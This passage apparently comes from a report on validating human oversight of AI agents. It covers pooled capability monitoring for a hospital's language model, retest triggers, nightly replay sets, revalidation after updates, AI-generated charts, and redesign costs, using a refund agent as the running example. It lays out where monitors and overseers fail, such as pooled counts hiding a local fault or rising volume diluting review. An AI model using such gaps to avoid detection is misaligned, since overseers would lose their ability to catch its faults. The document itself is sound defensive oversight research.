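The main weakness of a rehearsal is the time it takes. If each of the 12 overseers needs one day of training and one day of scenarios, a rehearsal takes 24 working days, not counting the testers' time. Repeating it for a monthly model update would take 288 days a year, more than one full-time job. Also, unlike the staff of a nuclear plant, who know when they have replaced a pump, a company that rents a model may not know that the supplier has changed it.

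### Monitoring by capability

A hospital may use one language model for dozens of jobs, and testing every job after every update would be a lot of work. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes organising monitoring around general capabilities, such as summarising, translating, extracting information and clinical reasoning. All applications that use the same model to summarise would then share one set of measurements and one dashboard. Automated checks, including AI judges, would screen outputs often and cheaply, and people would review the flagged cases.

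A conventional program that predicts sepsis is trained on a particular group of patients, so hospitals expect it to get worse as their patients change. A general language model wasn't trained on a comparable group, so its performance may depend more on prompts, outdated knowledge or the software around it than on changes in the patients. A weakness in summarising could also affect several applications at once.

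Kellogg and colleagues give the example of a hypothetical hospital where discharge summaries, visit notes and patient instructions each occasionally leave something out. The hospital sees the problem clearly only when it looks at all three together, and it finds that very long inputs are the cause.

Suppose each of the hospital's three applications produces 500 summaries a week, about 10 of which normally have an omission. The hospital investigates when the weekly count is more than two standard deviations above normal, which means more than 16 omissions in one application or more than 40 across all three.

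| Omissions in a week | Each application alone | All three together |
|---|---|---|
| All three rise from 10 to 15 | 15 each, no alert | 45, alert |
| One rises from 10 to 17 | 17, alert | 37, no alert |

Pooling makes a shared weakness easier to detect but can hide a local one. The hospital therefore needs both pooled and separate counts, which reduces the promised saving. Local weaknesses are probably common, because the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses.

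No trial has tested the proposal, and the list of capabilities is preliminary. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will still need their own monitoring, and that one repair may not work for every task. The larger gap for interface testers is that these measurements cover the model and not its overseers, so if omissions double, the hospital learns that overseers have more omissions to catch but not whether they are catching them.

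### Writing down what each test assumed

The remaining approach is to record, for every test, the conditions under which its result should hold, and then name the change that would trigger a new test. The refund team might keep a list like this:

| Layer | Assumption | Trigger for a new test |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | An overseer can check a refusal in three minutes | The average exceeds four minutes for a week |
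| Abstraction | Most serious faults change the refusal rate for some reason that customers give | More than a quarter of a month's confirmed faults left every rate unchanged |
| Encoding | Rates stay below 40%, the top of the chart | Any rate goes above 40% |
| Algorithm | The charts update within a minute at 10,000 requests a day | Volume passes 15,000, or an update takes longer than a minute |

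The thresholds are invented, but each one is a number that somebody could check without running a study.

Burugupalli and colleagues similarly recommend revalidating AI systems used in drug development after certain changes, including material changes to models, prompts, data sources, tools, access permissions and intended use. Old evidence carries over only if the system that produced it is similar enough to the current one in its configuration, data, permissions, place in the workflow and standard for passing. They also scale the amount of testing to the risk, which they calculate by multiplying the agent's autonomy score by factors for how hard its actions are to reverse, how hard they are to explain, and how much they could affect patients.

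An agent that helps design clinical trials scores 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 30.4, which is "very high". With a narrower set of factors, it scores 17.6 and drops to "high". Three of the four worked examples changed category this way, so an organisation could easily lower its testing burden by adjusting the factors. The framework draws on 113 sources and 18 expert interviews, but its examples don't measure whether reviewers catch more failures. Most of the team works for AstraZeneca, NVIDIA or IQVIA, which have an interest in companies adopting such agents.

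Whether an update is "material" is largely a matter of judgement, and nobody can judge an update they don't know about. The shop could instead monitor the agent's behaviour for changes. It could keep 1,000 past requests with known answers and run them through a copy of the agent every night. Because an AI model's answers can vary from run to run, the shop would first run the same version twice to measure the normal variation. If the answers differ on 8 requests between those two runs, but on 60 between last night's run and tonight's, something has changed, whether or not the supplier announced it.

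This replay would catch the reworded policy if the set contained enough requests about damaged goods, and could do so before an overseer noticed anything. It can't detect changes in how the system handles kinds of requests that the set leaves out. The list of assumptions has the same weakness, since nobody can write a trigger for an assumption they didn't know they were making. If the seeded-failure results get worse and no trigger has fired, the team should look for an assumption missing from the list.

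### Five changes to the refund agent

The table applies this approach to five changes. It assumes that the shop has already tested all four layers and that only one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Results that still stand |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | **Abstraction:** do the new version's faults still show up in the rates? **Algorithm:** the monitor's misses and false alarms, and the accuracy of AI summaries. Then a short seeded-failure test with overseers | **Domain:** who the overseers are and what they may do, unless the agent's job has grown. **Encoding:** how well they read the charts. **Algorithm:** the speed and arithmetic of the charts |
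| New tool, such as sending replacement goods | **Domain:** who may stop or undo a shipment? **Abstraction:** what must overseers see about shipments? **Encoding:** the new controls. **Algorithm:** whether the log and the monitor cover the new actions | All results for ordinary refunds, if a replay shows that the agent still handles them as before. Reading tests for unchanged charts |
| New returns policy | **Domain:** what now counts as a fault? **Abstraction:** do the categories still match the policy? **Algorithm:** the monitor, against a new answer key | **Encoding:** reading tests and the timing of controls. **Algorithm:** chart speed. Detection results for cases that the new policy treats in the same way |
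| New overseers | **Domain:** their skills, authority and other duties. **Abstraction:** a trial on whole cases. **Encoding:** can they read the charts and find the controls? Then a seeded-failure test | **Algorithm:** all results, including the monitor's accuracy |
| Ten times the volume | **Domain:** workload and staffing. **Abstraction:** can overseers still work from single cases, or do they need groups? **Encoding:** any list or chart that gets more crowded. **Algorithm:** delays under load | **Encoding:** reading tests for charts that look the same. **Algorithm:** the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates, if the mix of requests hasn't changed |

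The last row shows how the monitor's test can remain valid while the conclusion that one overseer can manage the flags becomes false. At 100,000 requests a day, the monitor from the earlier example would raise about 5,430 flags instead of 543, with the same accuracy. One overseer who checks 160 flags would see 3% of them instead of 29%.

Encoding results hold up best as the AI system changes, while the abstraction layer needs at least some new testing in every row. A team could start with a quick check, such as reviewing 20 recent faults to see which ones the screen would have revealed. If it would have revealed nearly all of them, a full field study can probably wait.

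Changes can also overlap. A new model may arrive in the same month as a new policy and three new overseers, and a validation result that holds after each change separately may not hold after all of them together. The NRC warns that many small modifications can leave a control room with inconsistent displays and staff who are unsure how each one works. For AI systems, it would be sensible to add a scheduled trigger, such as a full rehearsal once a year even if no single change called for one. This is stricter than nuclear practice, which deals with reactors whose physics doesn't change between inspections.

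### Displays that AI makes on demand

All of this assumes a fixed screen to test. *Towards Actionable Visualization* (Merino, Ghafari and Nierstrasz, 2026) argues that AI has made charts so easy to make that programmers can generate one for a single question and then throw it away. An overseer could likewise ask why refusals rose on Tuesday, get a chart that nobody has seen before, and close it a minute later.

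A chart generated on demand may exist for only a minute, which is too short for a laboratory experiment. Testing only the generator would still let some wrong charts through. If it produces a correct chart 98% of the time and an overseer requests 50 charts in a shift, she will see one wrong chart per shift on average and has a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If software also checks each chart against the source data and blocks 90% of the wrong ones, she will see a wrong chart about once every ten shifts. The organization should therefore test the generator thoroughly before use and check every display automatically as it appears.

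These checks are much easier if the AI model doesn't draw the chart itself. Merino and colleagues suggest having the model only translate the person's question into a specification, which conventional software turns into a chart. Testers can then validate a small set of chart types with real overseers in advance and restrict the generator to those. Merino and colleagues also recommend letting people trace every view back to its source data, and they call for benchmarks that measure whether generated views are faithful and support sound reasoning. Theirs is a position paper about software development and reports no user test.

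An automatic check can't establish whether the chart answers the right question. If the overseer asks about damaged goods and the generator counts the broader category of delivery problems, every number may still match the data. This is an error at the abstraction layer, and it could recur in a different form with each request. The chart should state in plain words what it counts, and the generator's test should include vague questions as well as clear ones.

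A fixed screen also helps overseers notice problems. An overseer requests a generated chart only after she suspects something, so these charts help more with investigation than with noticing. Vicente and Rasmussen rely on operators using the same interface for the same process long enough to recognise trouble at a glance. Overseers can't build that skill on charts that are always new, because they have little chance to learn what normal looks like. Alarms, basic rates and stop controls should stay where they are, with generated charts beside them.

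### What a redesign costs overseers

The same concern applies to ordinary redesigns. Suppose a new refund screen slows an overseer from three minutes per case to four for her first ten shifts. She checks 120 cases a shift instead of 160, so she loses 400 checks over those shifts. Once she has learned the screen, she is ten seconds faster per case than she was with the old one and can check about nine extra cases a shift. She needs roughly 43 more shifts to make up the loss. If the shop redesigns the screen again within ten weeks, she will have checked fewer cases than if it had kept the old one. The redesign could still be worthwhile if it helps her catch more faults, but may not be if it only saves a little time.

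Skills learned on an old interface can also interfere with using a new one, which the NRC calls negative transfer. If designers swap the buttons for pausing the whole agent and holding one group of refusals, an experienced overseer in a hurry may press the wrong one. Tests with new participants would miss this problem because they have no old habit to overcome, so testers should include people who know the old screen well and put them under time pressure. The NRC also wants plants to monitor for this problem during the first period of operation after a change.

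Leaving the old screen in place as a backup helps people adjust, and the NRC cites research showing that operators under stress often prefer the displays they know. But two screens can show different values for the same thing, and colleagues who prefer different screens may find it harder to work together.

Many updates don't require a new screen layout. The shop can retrain the monitor, correct the categories or change an alert threshold, and explain to overseers what has changed. It can introduce layout changes together, perhaps twice a year, with training and a rehearsal each time. Urgent faults should be fixed sooner. For example, if overseers can't see that the agent is refusing the wrong people, the shop should add a chart that shows this before the next scheduled update.
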